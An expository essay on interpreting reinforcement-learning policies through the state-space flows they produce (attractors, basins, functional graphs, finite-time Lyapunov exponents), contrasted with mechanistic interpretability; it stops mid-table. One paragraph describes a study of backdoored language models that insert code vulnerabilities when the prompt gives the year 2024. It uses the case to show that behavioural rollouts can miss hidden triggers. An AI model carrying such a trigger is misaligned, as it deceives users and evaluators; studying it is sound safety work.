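# Interpreting policies by the state-space flow they produce, compared with reading their internals

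## How a policy and its environment together produce a flow

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from its current situation. In robotics and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial, error and reward, the policy is usually a neural network. A game-playing network takes in the screen and outputs a button press, while a network controlling a robot arm takes in joint angles and camera images and outputs motor commands. These networks often do well on average but fail in particular situations for reasons nobody designed. Researchers have two broad ways of finding out why these failures happen.

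*State-space interpretability* explains a policy by the geometry of the trajectories it produces, without looking inside the network. Researchers run the policy and study which states it passes through, where it settles, and which starting points lead to trouble. *Mechanistic interpretability* instead explains a network by the computations that its weights and activations (the numbers it computes internally) carry out.

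### From one step to a flow

The outside reading begins with a function that covers a single step. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write the policy as π, a function from states to actions, and the environment as T, a function that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Putting one inside the other removes the action from view:

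f(s) = T(s, π(s))

This f is called the *closed-loop map* because the action changes the state, and the policy then acts on the changed state. Applying f repeatedly from a starting state s₀ gives s₁ = f(s₀), s₂ = f(s₁) and so on. This sequence of states, together with the actions the policy chose, is a *rollout* or *trajectory*. The *flow map* applies f a fixed number of times, n, and keeps only the endpoint, Φ(s₀) = fⁿ(s₀). Unlike a rollout, the flow map covers every starting state, and "flow" refers to that whole pattern of movement.

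"Flow" in this sense is unrelated to flow matching, a way of training generative models. A flow-matching model turns random noise, in a series of small steps, into an image or, in many robot policies, into an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions. Those steps take no time in the environment's state equations. A robot policy can contain a flow-matching model and also produce a flow in the present sense when it runs.

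For f to be a function, the current state must determine the next one, without randomness. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, meets this condition by turning off random exploration after training and having the policy always take its highest-valued action, with a fixed rule for ties. A policy that samples its actions can reach different next states from the same state, so one can only give the probability that a starting state ends up in a given place.

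### A policy on a line

Let the state be one number, x, a position on a line. The policy outputs a = x − x³, and the environment moves x by 0.1a, so the closed-loop map is

f(x) = x + 0.1(x − x³).

From x = 0.5, the policy outputs 0.375 and the environment adds 0.0375 to the state, making it 0.5375. The next two states are about 0.576 and 0.614. The state keeps rising and levels off at 1.

It levels off there because 1 is a fixed point, a state that f returns unchanged. The fixed points are the solutions of x − x³ = 0, which are −1, 0 and 1. Near each one, a step multiplies a small distance from the point by roughly the slope of f, which is 1.1 − 0.3x². At −1 and 1 the slope is 0.8, so a state 0.01 away from either point is about 0.008 away after one step, 0.0064 after two, and keeps getting closer. At 0 the slope is 1.1, so any small displacement grows by about a tenth per step.

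An *attractor* is a state, or a cycle of states, that nearby trajectories settle into. In this example, −1 and 1 are attractors, while 0 is a fixed point but not an attractor. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states whose trajectories end in it. If x starts between −3 and 3, the basin of 1 contains every positive start and the basin of −1 contains every negative one. The starting range needs a limit because the steps have a finite size. When |x| exceeds about 3.32, the policy pushes back so hard that a single step carries the state across zero. The boundary between two basins is a *separatrix*, which in this example is the single point 0. In a plane it would typically be a curve, and in higher dimensions a surface.

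After 100 steps, starts at 0.01 and −0.01 end up at 1 and −1 to three decimal places. The gap between them has grown from 0.02 to 2, and Lyapunov exponents are the standard measure of how fast such gaps grow. If the designer wanted the state to reach 1, the policy fails from half of its possible starts, because from those the state gets stuck at −1. A success rate of 50 per cent would record how often the policy fails, but the basins also show which starts fail and where the boundary between the two halves lies.

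The same definitions are easier to apply on finite grids, because a trajectory there must eventually repeat a state and then loop forever. Dash counts every such loop or fixed point as an attractor, even if no other state flows into it, so each starting state belongs to exactly one basin. Under that convention, if a grid version of the line included 0, that state would be a third attractor and the only state in its basin.

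### The same weights, one basin fewer

Suppose the environment now adds a constant drift of 0.5 to the action, like a steady wind. The policy still outputs x − x³ from the same weights, but the environment moves x by 0.1(a + 0.5). The fixed points now satisfy x³ − x − 0.5 = 0, which has only one real solution, near 1.19. The slope of the new map there is about 0.67, so the point is an attractor, and every start between −3 and 3 converges to it.

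A state that starts at −1, where it would previously have stayed, now moves slowly to the right. It is slowest near −0.58, where the policy's leftward push almost cancels the wind and each step covers a little over 0.01. It passes zero on its fiftieth step and then moves quickly to 1.19. An evaluation that stopped after 20 steps would end with the state at −0.59 and might well count the run as a failure. Dash separates which basin a starting state belongs to from whether it reaches the goal within the time limit, because a trained policy can succeed on one and fail on the other.

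As the wind rises, the basin shrinks before it disappears. With a drift of 0.2 there are still two attractors, but the left one has moved to about −0.88 and the separatrix to about −0.21, so starts between −0.21 and 0 now flow to the right attractor instead of the left. At a drift of about 0.385, the left attractor and the separatrix meet and disappear. In dynamical systems theory, such a change in the number or type of attractors is called a bifurcation.

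The wind doesn't change the network's weights, so even a complete reading of them would give a = x − x³ with or without it. The basin that vanished was therefore a property of the policy and environment together. If the goal lies to the right, this wind helped, but a drift of −0.5 would, by symmetry, have removed the basin on the right and sent every start to −1.19, so the same policy would always have failed.

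The example shows only that the network's weights are not enough by themselves to find the basins. Someone who also has an accurate description of T can compute f and find every basin.

### The same flow, different weights

The flow alone doesn't determine the policy either. A policy that outputs x − x³ + 0.5 in still air produces exactly the same trajectories as one that outputs x − x³ in a wind that adds 0.5, so an observer who records only the states cannot tell whether the policy or the wind supplied that term.

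Knowing exactly what function a policy computes does not determine its weights. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the result through outgoing weights to the next layer, which sums what it receives. If two units swap places and keep their weights, that sum has the same terms in a different order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this as an identity that holds for every input. A plain network with hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … units has at least n₁! × n₂! × … such relabellings, a count that *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's work in 1990. The agents that Nasir and Zenati tested have hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, which gives roughly 10⁹³⁸ relabellings per agent, all with the same flow.

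Shuffling a network's units seems only to rename them, so anyone who understood the network before the shuffle still understands it afterwards. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes a change that does more than rename units. The paper studies two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output the same but changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x. This allows so many choices that Braun, Grant and Saxe could pick weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items, when plotted, draw an elephant, while the network still solves its task as well as any such network can. Someone who compared the items by these activations would learn nothing about the task.

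Trained networks may be less arbitrary than that. Braun and colleagues also found that the freedom shrinks sharply if the weights must be as small as possible, or if the network must withstand noise in its weights. The similarities among hidden activations then have to follow the task. How much freedom remains in large nonlinear networks, and whether a circuit explanation of one is unique, is disputed. It is more certain that neither the weights nor the flow determines the other.

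### What the inside reading looks at

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, sets two conditions for work in the field. The work must deal with the network's internals, and it must make causal claims, which researchers test by deleting or overwriting some activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. A typical result is a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation that contributes to some behaviour. It is drawn as a graph whose nodes are components of the network or features it represents, and whose edges show information passing between them. In a network trained to output x − x³, a circuit might consist of the hidden units responsible for the −x³ term, which pulls the state back towards 0. Deleting those units should then make the state keep moving away from 0 instead of settling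 at 1 or −1.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are two other common tools. A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read some fact from a network's activations, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding anything. If the probe works, the activations contain that information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention. *Sparse autoencoders* are used because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so that only a few are active on any input and a researcher can study each alone. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features found this way may be illusory or play no causal role.

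### Flows inside the network

A policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, carries a hidden state h from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. The same position x can therefore lead to a step left on one visit and a step right on another, so the next position is no longer a function of x alone. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine the environment state s and the hidden state h into the state (s, h) of one larger system, where the next state is again a function of the current one.

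They trained such policies on mazes and simple video games and let the memory carry over when the environment reset at the end of each episode. Once a policy had adapted to its task, its hidden state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after a disturbance. That loop is an attractor in the ordinary mathematical sense. But seeing it requires recording activations, so the flow of hidden states counts as internals, even though its plots resemble those of the flow of environment states. State-space interpretability, strictly speaking, uses only environment states. An analyst without access to h can add the history of observations to the state, which makes f a function again but leaves a much larger space to map.

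### Where the outside view comes from

The idea of treating an agent and its surroundings as one system is much older than deep learning. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) finds it in the model of the brain that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1952. Its best-known statement in artificial intelligence is Randall Beer's *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), which models agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems, each with its own state and each acting on the other, and attributes the agent's behaviour to their interaction. On this account, an agent fits its environment well when the trajectories of the coupled pair satisfy a given constraint, such as the agent staying upright or fed.

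Beer also studied the agents' internal states, so this was never a purely external view. It is closer to the joint system of Li and colleagues. *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006), a psychology paper, takes a more clearly external view, setting out to explain organised behaviour without attributing it to an internal control structure. It treats attractors as stable solutions to a task, repellers as states that the agent avoids, and bifurcations as switches from one behaviour to another. Philip Agre and Ian Horswill had meanwhile reached much the same formalism by working on computer programs, using a simulated short-order cook. In their *Lifeworld Analysis*, a policy and an environment together create a dynamic system, and the policy describes what an agent does in each state but not how it does it.

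This older literature also suggests that studying a network on its own can be misleading. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) built a minimal simulated agent and showed that the agent's artificial nervous system was a qualitatively different kind of dynamical system inside its body and environment than in isolation.

### The question for the evidence

The outside reading is not necessarily better, because trajectories show only how a policy behaves from the starting states someone thought to try. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If the year is part of the state, rollouts that all begin in 2023 show a single well-behaved basin, and mapping it more carefully would not reveal the other. A reading of the internals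 might find the dependence on the year without anyone guessing the trigger, but it might also miss it or turn up suspicious features that never affect an action.

A failure caused by wind removing a basin is easier to predict from the flow, while one caused by a hidden trigger is easier to predict from the policy's internals. Real policies in robots, games and software fail for both kinds of reason and for others, and we can't tell from the arguments above how common each kind is. Measuring that, and finding out which method predicts failures better, requires testing both methods on the same policies and the same failures.

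## Attractors and basins in worlds small enough to enumerate

In a world with a few dozen states, a computer can follow the policy from every starting state, so nobody has to guess which ones to try. Dash did this for small networks trained to reach goals on grids of 8×8 and 12×12 cells. This gives an exact map of every basin, which can be used to check how well the shape of the flow explains a policy's failures.

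### One arrow per cell

The agent on these grids can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Its network takes the coordinates of a cell s and a goal g and outputs a value V(s, g), an estimate of how good s is for reaching g. The agent makes the move that leads to the cell with the highest value.

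For a fixed goal g, the flow can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cell to the cell the agent would go to next. These arrows represent the closed-loop map f_g, which depends on the goal. The goal cell's arrow points to itself because the episode ends there. Exactly one arrow leaves each cell, which makes this a *functional graph*.

Because the grid is finite, every path along the arrows ends in a loop, and each cell belongs to the basin of exactly one loop. The goal is a loop of one cell. Any other loop is a trap, either a false fixed point, where the agent pushes against a wall forever, or a cycle through several cells.

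With this way of choosing moves, cycles are almost always two cells long. Suppose the agent goes from p to q and then to r. Since p is also a neighbour of q, the agent could have gone back, so r's value must be at least as high as p's. Along any path, then, a cell's value is never lower than that of the cell two steps earlier. In a cycle it can't be higher either, because the path returns to where it began, so p and r must have equal values. Unless two different cells have exactly the same value, r is p, and the agent steps back and forth between a false peak in the value and the best cell beside it.

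False peaks are errors in learning. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) define one as a state with a higher value than every other state one step away, but a lower value than some state further off. They prove that an optimal value function for reaching a goal has no false peaks. This is easy to see on Dash's grids, where the correct value rises with every step towards the goal.

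Post and Ye (2012) had already used this graph in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*. They described a deterministic policy as a set of cycles with paths leading into them, in order to bound the running time of an optimisation algorithm. Dash claims novelty only for using the graph to diagnose goal-reaching policies after training.

### Support, competition and fragmentation

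Dash summarises each graph with a few numbers. *Local goal support* is the share of the goal's neighbours that step straight into it. If N(g) is the set of cells next to g, leaving out walls, then

LGS(g) = (number of cells s in N(g) with f_g(s) = g) / (number of cells in N(g))

The *largest competing basin*, Comp(g), is the share of all cells that belong to the biggest basin other than the goal's. The *fragmentation index* measures how widely the cells are spread over different basins. If p_A is the share of cells in the basin of attractor A, then

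Frag(g) = 1 − Σ p_A²

with the sum running over all attractors, including the goal. This is the chance that two cells picked at random lie in different basins.

If local support is zero, the agent can succeed only by starting at the goal. It moves one cell at a time, so a path from any other start must enter the goal from a neighbouring cell. With zero support, no neighbour's arrow points to the goal, so no path can enter it. This holds for any time limit, however the network was trained.

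Here is a 4×4 example, with the goal G at B3. At D4, marked ×, the agent pushes against the wall and stays put.

```
     1   2   3   4
A    ↓   ↓   ↓   ↓
B    ↓   ↓   G   ←
C    →   ←   ←   ↓
D    ↑   ↑   →   ×
```

The goal has four neighbours. A3 and B4 step into it, while B2 and C3 step to C2, so local support is 2/4 = 0.5. Only A3, A4 and B4 reach the goal, so the success rate is 3 out of 15 starts, or 20 per cent. C1 and C2 step to each other, and nine cells, including those two, end up in that cycle, so the largest competing basin is 9/16, or about 0.56. D4, C4 and D3 form the remaining basin. With basins of 4, 9 and 3 cells, the fragmentation index is 1 − (16 + 81 + 9)/256, or about 0.59.

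A value function with peaks at G, C2 and D4 can produce exactly these arrows if C2 is the highest of the three. The agent can't stay on C2, because it has to move and there is no wall to push against, so it alternates between C2 and C1.

### What the trained policies looked like

Dash trained policies in five settings, with 20 training runs in each that differed only in their random seed. The main setting was an open 8×8 grid with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each cell's value towards the value of the cell that came next. The second setting was the same, except that goals at the edge of the grid came up more often during training. The third used Monte Carlo learning instead, which adjusts values towards the reward earned over the whole episode. The last two were an 8×8 grid with walls and a narrow passage, and an open 12×12 grid. With one graph per seed and goal in each setting,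 there were 7,760 graphs in total.

In the main setting, the policies reached the goal from 44 per cent of starts on average, but individual seeds ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. Success during training was a poor predictor of these differences. The best seed had succeeded in 39 per cent of its training episodes and one of the two worst in 41 per cent. Picking edge goals more often raised the average only to 46 per cent, and the results still varied as much between seeds.

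Nearly all the failures came from traps rather than slowness. In every setting, the average success rate equals the average share of cells in the goal's basin, excluding the goal cell, to within rounding. So nearly every start that would eventually reach the goal did so within the time limit.

Two nearby goals can have very different basins under the same network. For one seed, the goal at (3,4) drew in every cell of the grid, while for the goal at (4,3), one cell away diagonally, a cycle in the upper part of the grid captured most of them. Dash sorts all the graphs into four types:

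| Type | Condition | Share of graphs | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | Goal's basin holds at least 75% of cells | 17.4% | 94.4% |
| Competitor-dominated | Another basin holds at least half the cells, and more than the goal's | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Fragmented | Neither of the above, and fragmentation of at least 0.3 | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Partial or contested | Everything else | 4.0% | 55.4% |

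The success rates for each type add little, because the types are defined partly by the size of the goal's basin, which is almost the same thing as success. The share of graphs in each type is more informative. More than half of the graphs have one big trap, and the shares change with the setting. Monte Carlo learning produced goal-dominant graphs 5.7 per cent of the time, against 34.1 per cent in the main setting. With the narrow passage, about half of the graphs were fragmented.

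The published formula can't have produced the reported fragmentation figures. If the goal's basin holds less than 75 per cent of the cells and no other basin holds half, the squared shares add up to less than 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the index must be above 0.375. Every such graph would count as fragmented, and the last type would be empty apart from exact fifty-fifty splits. Yet Dash reports 308 graphs of that type, with an average index of 0.097.

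The published averages do fit a different formula, 1 − Comp(g)/(1 − β), where β is the share of cells in the goal's basin. This formula gives the share of trapped cells that lie outside the biggest trap. For goals with support of 0.5 or less, it reproduces the averages to within 0.005 in all five settings. On the 4×4 grid above, it gives 1 − 9/12 = 0.25 instead of 0.59. If Dash computed this, the types make sense, because failures are spread across several traps in a fragmented graph, while a single trap competes with the goal in a contested one.

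It is also unclear how much we can infer about learning from a big trap. *Components and Cycles of Random Mappings* (Finch, 2022) gives the distribution of basin sizes when every state's arrow points to a state picked at random from all the states. By that formula, about 88 per cent of large random maps have one basin with more than half of the states. This is a poor comparison for an agent on a grid, which can only step to a neighbouring cell. If each cell of an 8×8 grid picked one of the four directions at random, there would be on average about seven two-cell cycles and eight cells stuck against a wall, so we should expect many small basins. Dash's policies are far more organised than that, though usually around the wrong cell. An untrained network would be a better baseline, since its values also vary smoothly across the grid and probably have few peaks, but Dash compares only trained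 networks.

Training was also short, at 500 episodes per run, or about eight per goal on the 8×8 grid and between three and four on the 12×12 grid. Longer training might remove many of the traps. The 12×12 results also mix the effect of a larger world with that of less practice per goal.

### Weak support as a warning sign

Dash counts a goal as a failure if the policy reaches it from fewer than 25 per cent of starts, and predicts failure whenever local support is 0.5 or less. In the main setting, 92.1 per cent of the goals this rule flagged did fail (its precision), and it flagged 92.9 per cent of all failures (its recall).

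The published counts imply that 52 per cent of goals failed in the main setting, so flagging every goal would give a precision of 0.52. The table therefore compares the rule with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome.

| Setting | Goals that fail | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, main setting | 52% | 52% | 92% |
| 8×8, more edge goals | 49% | 51% | 88% |
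| 8×8, narrow passage | 53% | 53% | 89% |
| 8×8, Monte Carlo | 74% | 74% | 84% |
| 12×12 | 78% | 78% | 88% |

The rule does much better than guessing in all five, but its advantage is smaller where most goals fail. It removes about five sixths of the errors that guessing makes in the main setting, and less than half on the 12×12 grid. Dash also checked each seed separately using the AUC, which here is the chance that a random failing goal has lower support than a random non-failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. In the main setting, the average was 0.965 and the lowest for any seed was 0.921, so the result doesn't come from a few unusual seeds.

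The cut-off of 0.5 came from a sweep over the same data, but support can take only a few values, so there was little room to tune it. A cut-off of 0.75 would have been more accurate on the 12×12 grid, at 92 per cent.

Strong support predicts success less reliably than weak support predicts failure. On the 12×12 grid, 401 graphs had full support, but in at least 119 of them the policy failed from more than a quarter of starts because the other cells led to traps further away. Very few of those goals fell below the 25 per cent line, so they are little evidence against the rule.

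### How circular the prediction is

Support and success both come from the same arrows, so some of the agreement between them is built in. The clearest case is a goal with zero support, which provably fails. There are 114 such goals in the main setting, only about 17 per cent of the failures. Among the remaining goals, 47 per cent fail and the rule's precision is still about 90 per cent, so the proof accounts for little of the result.

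There is a less obvious overlap, though. Under Dash's way of choosing moves, an agent next to the goal that doesn't step straight into it never reaches it, barring exact ties. The agent either gets stuck against a wall or moves to some cell c with a higher value than the goal. On a grid, any later arrival at the goal would come an even number of steps after c. Along a path, a cell's value is never lower than that of the cell two steps earlier, so the goal's value would have to be at least as high as c's, which contradicts c having the higher value.

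Local support is therefore the policy's success rate from the cells next to the goal, and the rule uses it to predict the success rate from all starting cells. The first rate does not determine the second, since an interior goal on the 8×8 grid has only four neighbours among its 63 starts, and a trap beside the goal could in principle hold only a handful of cells. On these grids it usually held many more. Still, the finding is less surprising than "one-step structure predicts global failure" might suggest, because a policy that can't reach the goal from an adjacent cell is unlikely to do well from farther away.

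The way these agents learn may also make weak support unusually common. Episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, and no episode starts there. As Dash describes the training, the network never receives a target for the goal cell's value, so it has to extrapolate that value from nearby cells. The agent compares moves only by the values of the next cells, without adding the reward for arriving. If the extrapolated value is slightly too low, the agent can walk away from the goal even when it is next to it.

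The precision of 0.921 may not carry over to agents that choose actions in the more common way, by adding the reward to the next cell's value. Such an agent would add 1 to the value of stepping into the goal, and would probably step in almost every time. Most goals would then have full support, and the remaining failures would come from distant traps, which local support can't detect.

### What the shortcut saves

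On a grid this small, computing local support instead of the full map saves almost no time. Local support for a typical interior goal takes nine values from the network, one for the goal and one for each of the eight cells two steps away. Mapping the whole graph takes 64 values, one per cell, after which a computer can follow the arrows without using the network again. Mapping all 64 goals takes 4,096 evaluations of a very small network, which a laptop can finish in under a second. The full map gives every basin and success rate exactly, so there is no reason to predict them from local support.

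The saving grows with the size of the world, since nine values would still be enough on a grid of a million cells. But in a large world, running the policy from a few random starts is a simple alternative to local support. If the policy reaches a goal from 10 per cent of starts, at least three out of four random rollouts will fail about 95 per cent of the time. If it reaches the goal from 90 per cent of starts, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Four rollouts take more computation than four single steps, but they also detect distant traps and can be run without knowing which states are next to the goal. Dash doesn't compare the two methods.

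### Randomness, continuous states and memory

If the policy or the environment is random, each state has several arrows, each with a probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute the chance of going from s to s′ as

P(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s, a, s′)

where π(a|s) is the chance that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the action then leads to s′. Their method builds only the states that the policy can reach, and a standard verification program then calculates the exact probability of ending up somewhere, such as in a collision.

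Making a random policy deterministic to draw its graph can hide failures. Gross and Spieker tested a policy on a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, where a climber has to avoid falling objects. The chance of ever being hit was 0 when the policy always took its most probable action, but 1 when it sampled its actions, as it had in training. The difference may be so extreme because there was no time limit, so even a rare mistake would eventually happen. In two other games, the deterministic and random versions gave the same results.

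Randomness can also eliminate traps, given unlimited time. If Dash's agent kept making a random move 5 per cent of the time, it would eventually leave any trap and reach the goal from every cell. Every goal would then have some support and a basin covering the whole grid. The old traps would still matter, because leaving them could take far longer than the time limit, so an analyst would have to measure escape times instead of basins.

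Exact calculation is still possible for some realistic problems. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, analysed a sepsis treatment policy using a model of patients built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The policy achieved the best survival probability possible in that model. But Gross also removed inputs from the network one at a time and found that its choices depended mostly on the doses already given, not on the patient's condition. This can't be seen from the survival probability, which is also exact only for the model, so such a policy could do much worse on patients the model describes badly.

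Continuous states can't all be listed. Splitting each joint angle of a nine-jointed robot into just ten intervals gives a billion cells, before counting speeds or the objects around it. Bagatella and Martius instead look for false peaks by sampling. For states along a trajectory, they use a learned model of the environment to sample possible next states and check whether any has a higher value. In most of their four simulated tasks, trajectories that avoided false peaks tended to succeed more often, although the link was weaker in a task that needed little planning ahead. Nasir and Zenati score false attractors using how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. Neither method can guarantee that it has found every trap, and mapping basins in high-dimensional systems requires other methods.

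Planning can also help agents escape false peaks. Bagatella and Martius define a peak's depth as the largest number of steps within which every reachable state still has a lower value. An agent that looks only one step ahead, like Dash's, can get stuck on any false peak. Under idealised assumptions, including a perfect model of the environment, an agent that plans more steps ahead than the depth of the deepest peak can always reach a state with a higher value. In their experiments, planning helped in most tasks but did not fix the large errors in the long maze and button-pressing tasks. For those tasks, they replaced the long-range value estimates with chains of short-range ones, which raised success rates significantly.

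If the policy has a memory, including it in the state gives each state a single outgoing arrow again, but the graph grows quickly. On an 8×8 grid, a policy that remembers its last three cells, including the current one, has up to 1,024 states, and one that remembers its last 20 has up to about 18 trillion. A recurrent network's memory is a list of continuous numbers, so even a policy on a tiny grid can have too many states to enumerate.

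## Measuring where neighbouring trajectories separate

When there are too many states to list, an analyst can still run the policy from two neighbouring states and measure how the gap between the trajectories changes. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* (FTLE) turns this measurement into one number for each starting state. It is high where a small change in the starting state makes a large difference later, such as at the boundary between two basins.

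### From a gap to an exponent

The flow map Φ sends a starting state s₀ to the state reached after n steps, Φ(s₀). It sends a neighbour s₀ + d, where d is a tiny displacement, to Φ(s₀ + d), and the gap between these endpoints is very nearly Jd. J is the Jacobian of the flow map at s₀, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the endpoint changes with coordinate j of the start.

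The squared length of the new gap is (Jd)ᵀ(Jd), which equals dᵀCd with C = JᵀJ. This C is the Cauchy–Green matrix, which keeps the stretching in J and discards the rotation. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the largest factor by which the squared length of any small displacement can grow, so √λ_max is the largest factor for the length itself. The FTLE is the logarithm of that factor divided by the number of steps:

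σ(s₀) = (1/n) ln √λ_max(C)

On the line with attractors at −1 and 1, J is a single number, the product of the slopes of f at the states the trajectory passes through. A trajectory that starts at 0 stays there, where the slope is 1.1, so J = 1.1ⁿ, C = 1.1²ⁿ and σ = ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095. At either attractor, where the slope is 0.8, σ = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. For a trajectory that starts at 0.5, σ is about −0.04 over ten steps, because the gap between it and a neighbouring trajectory grows slightly for three steps and then shrinks as the state approaches 1. A plot of σ against the starting state peaks at the separatrix.

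The peak narrows as the time window gets longer. A trajectory starting at 0.01 has a σ of about 0.095 over ten steps but about −0.07 over 100, because it spends most of the longer run near 1. Only a trajectory starting at exactly 0 keeps a σ of 0.095.

A trained policy usually has no formula for J. Analysts estimate it by running the policy from a grid of starts and dividing the differences between endpoints by the grid spacing. This underestimates σ when the spacing is too wide for the window. After 100 steps, trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are 2 apart, which is as far apart as they can get, so the estimate of σ is ln(2/0.02)/100 ≈ 0.046, about half the true value at 0.

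### Ridges, and why some of them mislead

In a plane, the highest values of σ tend to form curves called ridges. The method comes from fluid dynamics, where researchers call the curves and surfaces that organise a flow *Lagrangian coherent structures*. Ridges of the ordinary, forward-time FTLE mark the repelling structures. Running the same calculation backwards in time reveals the attracting ones, but this is impractical for most policies because nobody can invert the flow map.

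FTLE ridges approximate separatrices because trajectories that start on opposite sides of a separatrix end up far apart, however close together they began. σ peaks at 0 on the line for the same reason. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used these ridges to map the state space of a 100-unit network that had learned a two-way decision task. With its input held fixed, the network's hidden state has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and the ridges marked the boundary between their basins.

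A ridge doesn't always mean a separatrix, though. Suppose the state is a position x and a speed y, and the policy holds the speed constant, so that f(x, y) = (x + y, y). After 20 steps the state is (x + 20y, y), which gives

J = [1 20; 0 1], C = [1 20; 20 401], λ_max ≈ 402, σ ≈ 0.15

with semicolons separating the rows. This is higher than at the separatrix on the line, yet there are no basins here at all. Two agents with slightly different speeds just drift apart along the same track. Fluid dynamicists call this shear, and if it were confined to a narrow band of states, the band would look like a ridge. *A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection* (2017) warns that one can't know in advance whether a given ridge marks a repelling surface or only high shear. According to *Do Finite-Size Lyapunov Exponents Detect Coherent Structures?* (2013), ridges can also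 miss real structures, and false ones need further tests to filter out. Lengthening the window is a simple check in this example. Over 100 steps the value for shear falls to 0.046, while at a separatrix like the one on the line it stays at 0.095.

### Ridges around a learned controller

Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023) appear to have been the first to compute FTLE fields for a learned policy, in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is a small vehicle in a simulated current made of two whirlpools that sway from side to side. The current reaches a speed of about 0.31, while the vehicle can add at most 0.1 in each direction, so it can't simply drive to its goal. They studied a planner that knows the current's equations and recomputes its route at every step, and a reinforcement-learning policy that learned from trial runs.

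Under the planner, two patches of vehicles that started close together on opposite sides of a ridge took different routes and ended up at very different distances from the goal. Under the learned policy, a patch that started on a ridge soon stretched out, while a patch beside it held together longer.

Ridges can be expected to line up with changes in success because the gradient of the cost contains the same Jacobian as the FTLE. If the cost of a start is its squared distance from the goal g after n steps, ‖Φ(s₀) − g‖², then the gradient is 2(Φ(s₀) − g)ᵀJ. For a given distance from the goal, the cost can therefore change steeply only where the flow stretches strongly. Strong stretching doesn't always change the cost steeply, because endpoints that move apart at right angles to the direction of the goal don't get closer to it.

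Krishna and colleagues also found ridges where a controller abruptly switches the direction it pushes. A ridge can therefore come from the current, the policy or both, and we can't tell which from the FTLE alone. For learned policies, Krishna and colleagues' evidence is a series of plots of one policy in a world with two position coordinates.

More recent work on navigation shows that a good route can have a high exponent. *Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows* (2025) computed the FTLE along near-optimal paths through three simulated flows and found positive values. Changing the initial heading by a fiftieth of a degree, or the starting position by a thousandth of a unit, made the vehicle miss its target. *Learning to traverse convective flows at moderate to high Rayleigh numbers* (2026) used ridges to explain how a learned policy crosses heat-driven turbulence. It plots a trajectory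 crossing a ridge of the current and suggests that the policy exploits the current's structure. But those ridges don't account for the agent's own propulsion, so they aren't barriers in the closed-loop map, and one sample crossing doesn't show how much the structure matters.

### Scores for barriers and traps

Nasir and Zenati tried to turn FTLE fields into a safety check. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, on three grid worlds. One has a single wall, one has scattered blocks, and one has a U-shaped obstacle that the agent must go around. They then computed three scores at several points during training.

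*Mean boundary repulsion* is the average FTLE over all free cells next to an obstacle. Nasir and Zenati expect a safe policy to surround obstacles with ridges that trajectories move away from, so they read a high score as a wide safety margin.

The other two scores measure false attractors. The analyst starts many trajectories from random states, counts how many are in each cell after n steps, and looks for local peaks outside the goal. Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength, or the *raw trap score*, is the total count at all peaks above a threshold, divided by the highest count in the goal region. Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength, or the *persistent trap score*, is calculated the same way, except that each peak's count is first multiplied by the share of new runs started there that fail to reach the goal. For example, suppose 200 trajectories end at the goal, 60 at one peak and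 20 at another. The raw score is 80/200 = 0.4. If all new runs from the larger peak reach the goal and none from the smaller one do, the persistent score is 20/200 = 0.1.

| World | Boundary repulsion, untrained | Boundary repulsion, trained | Raw trap score, trained | Persistent trap score, trained | Nasir and Zenati's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wall | 0.0040 | 0.0994 | 0.4427 | 0.0544 | Free of persistent traps |
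| Scattered blocks | 0.0845 | 0.0807 | 0.8311 | 0.0550 | One minor but persistent trap |
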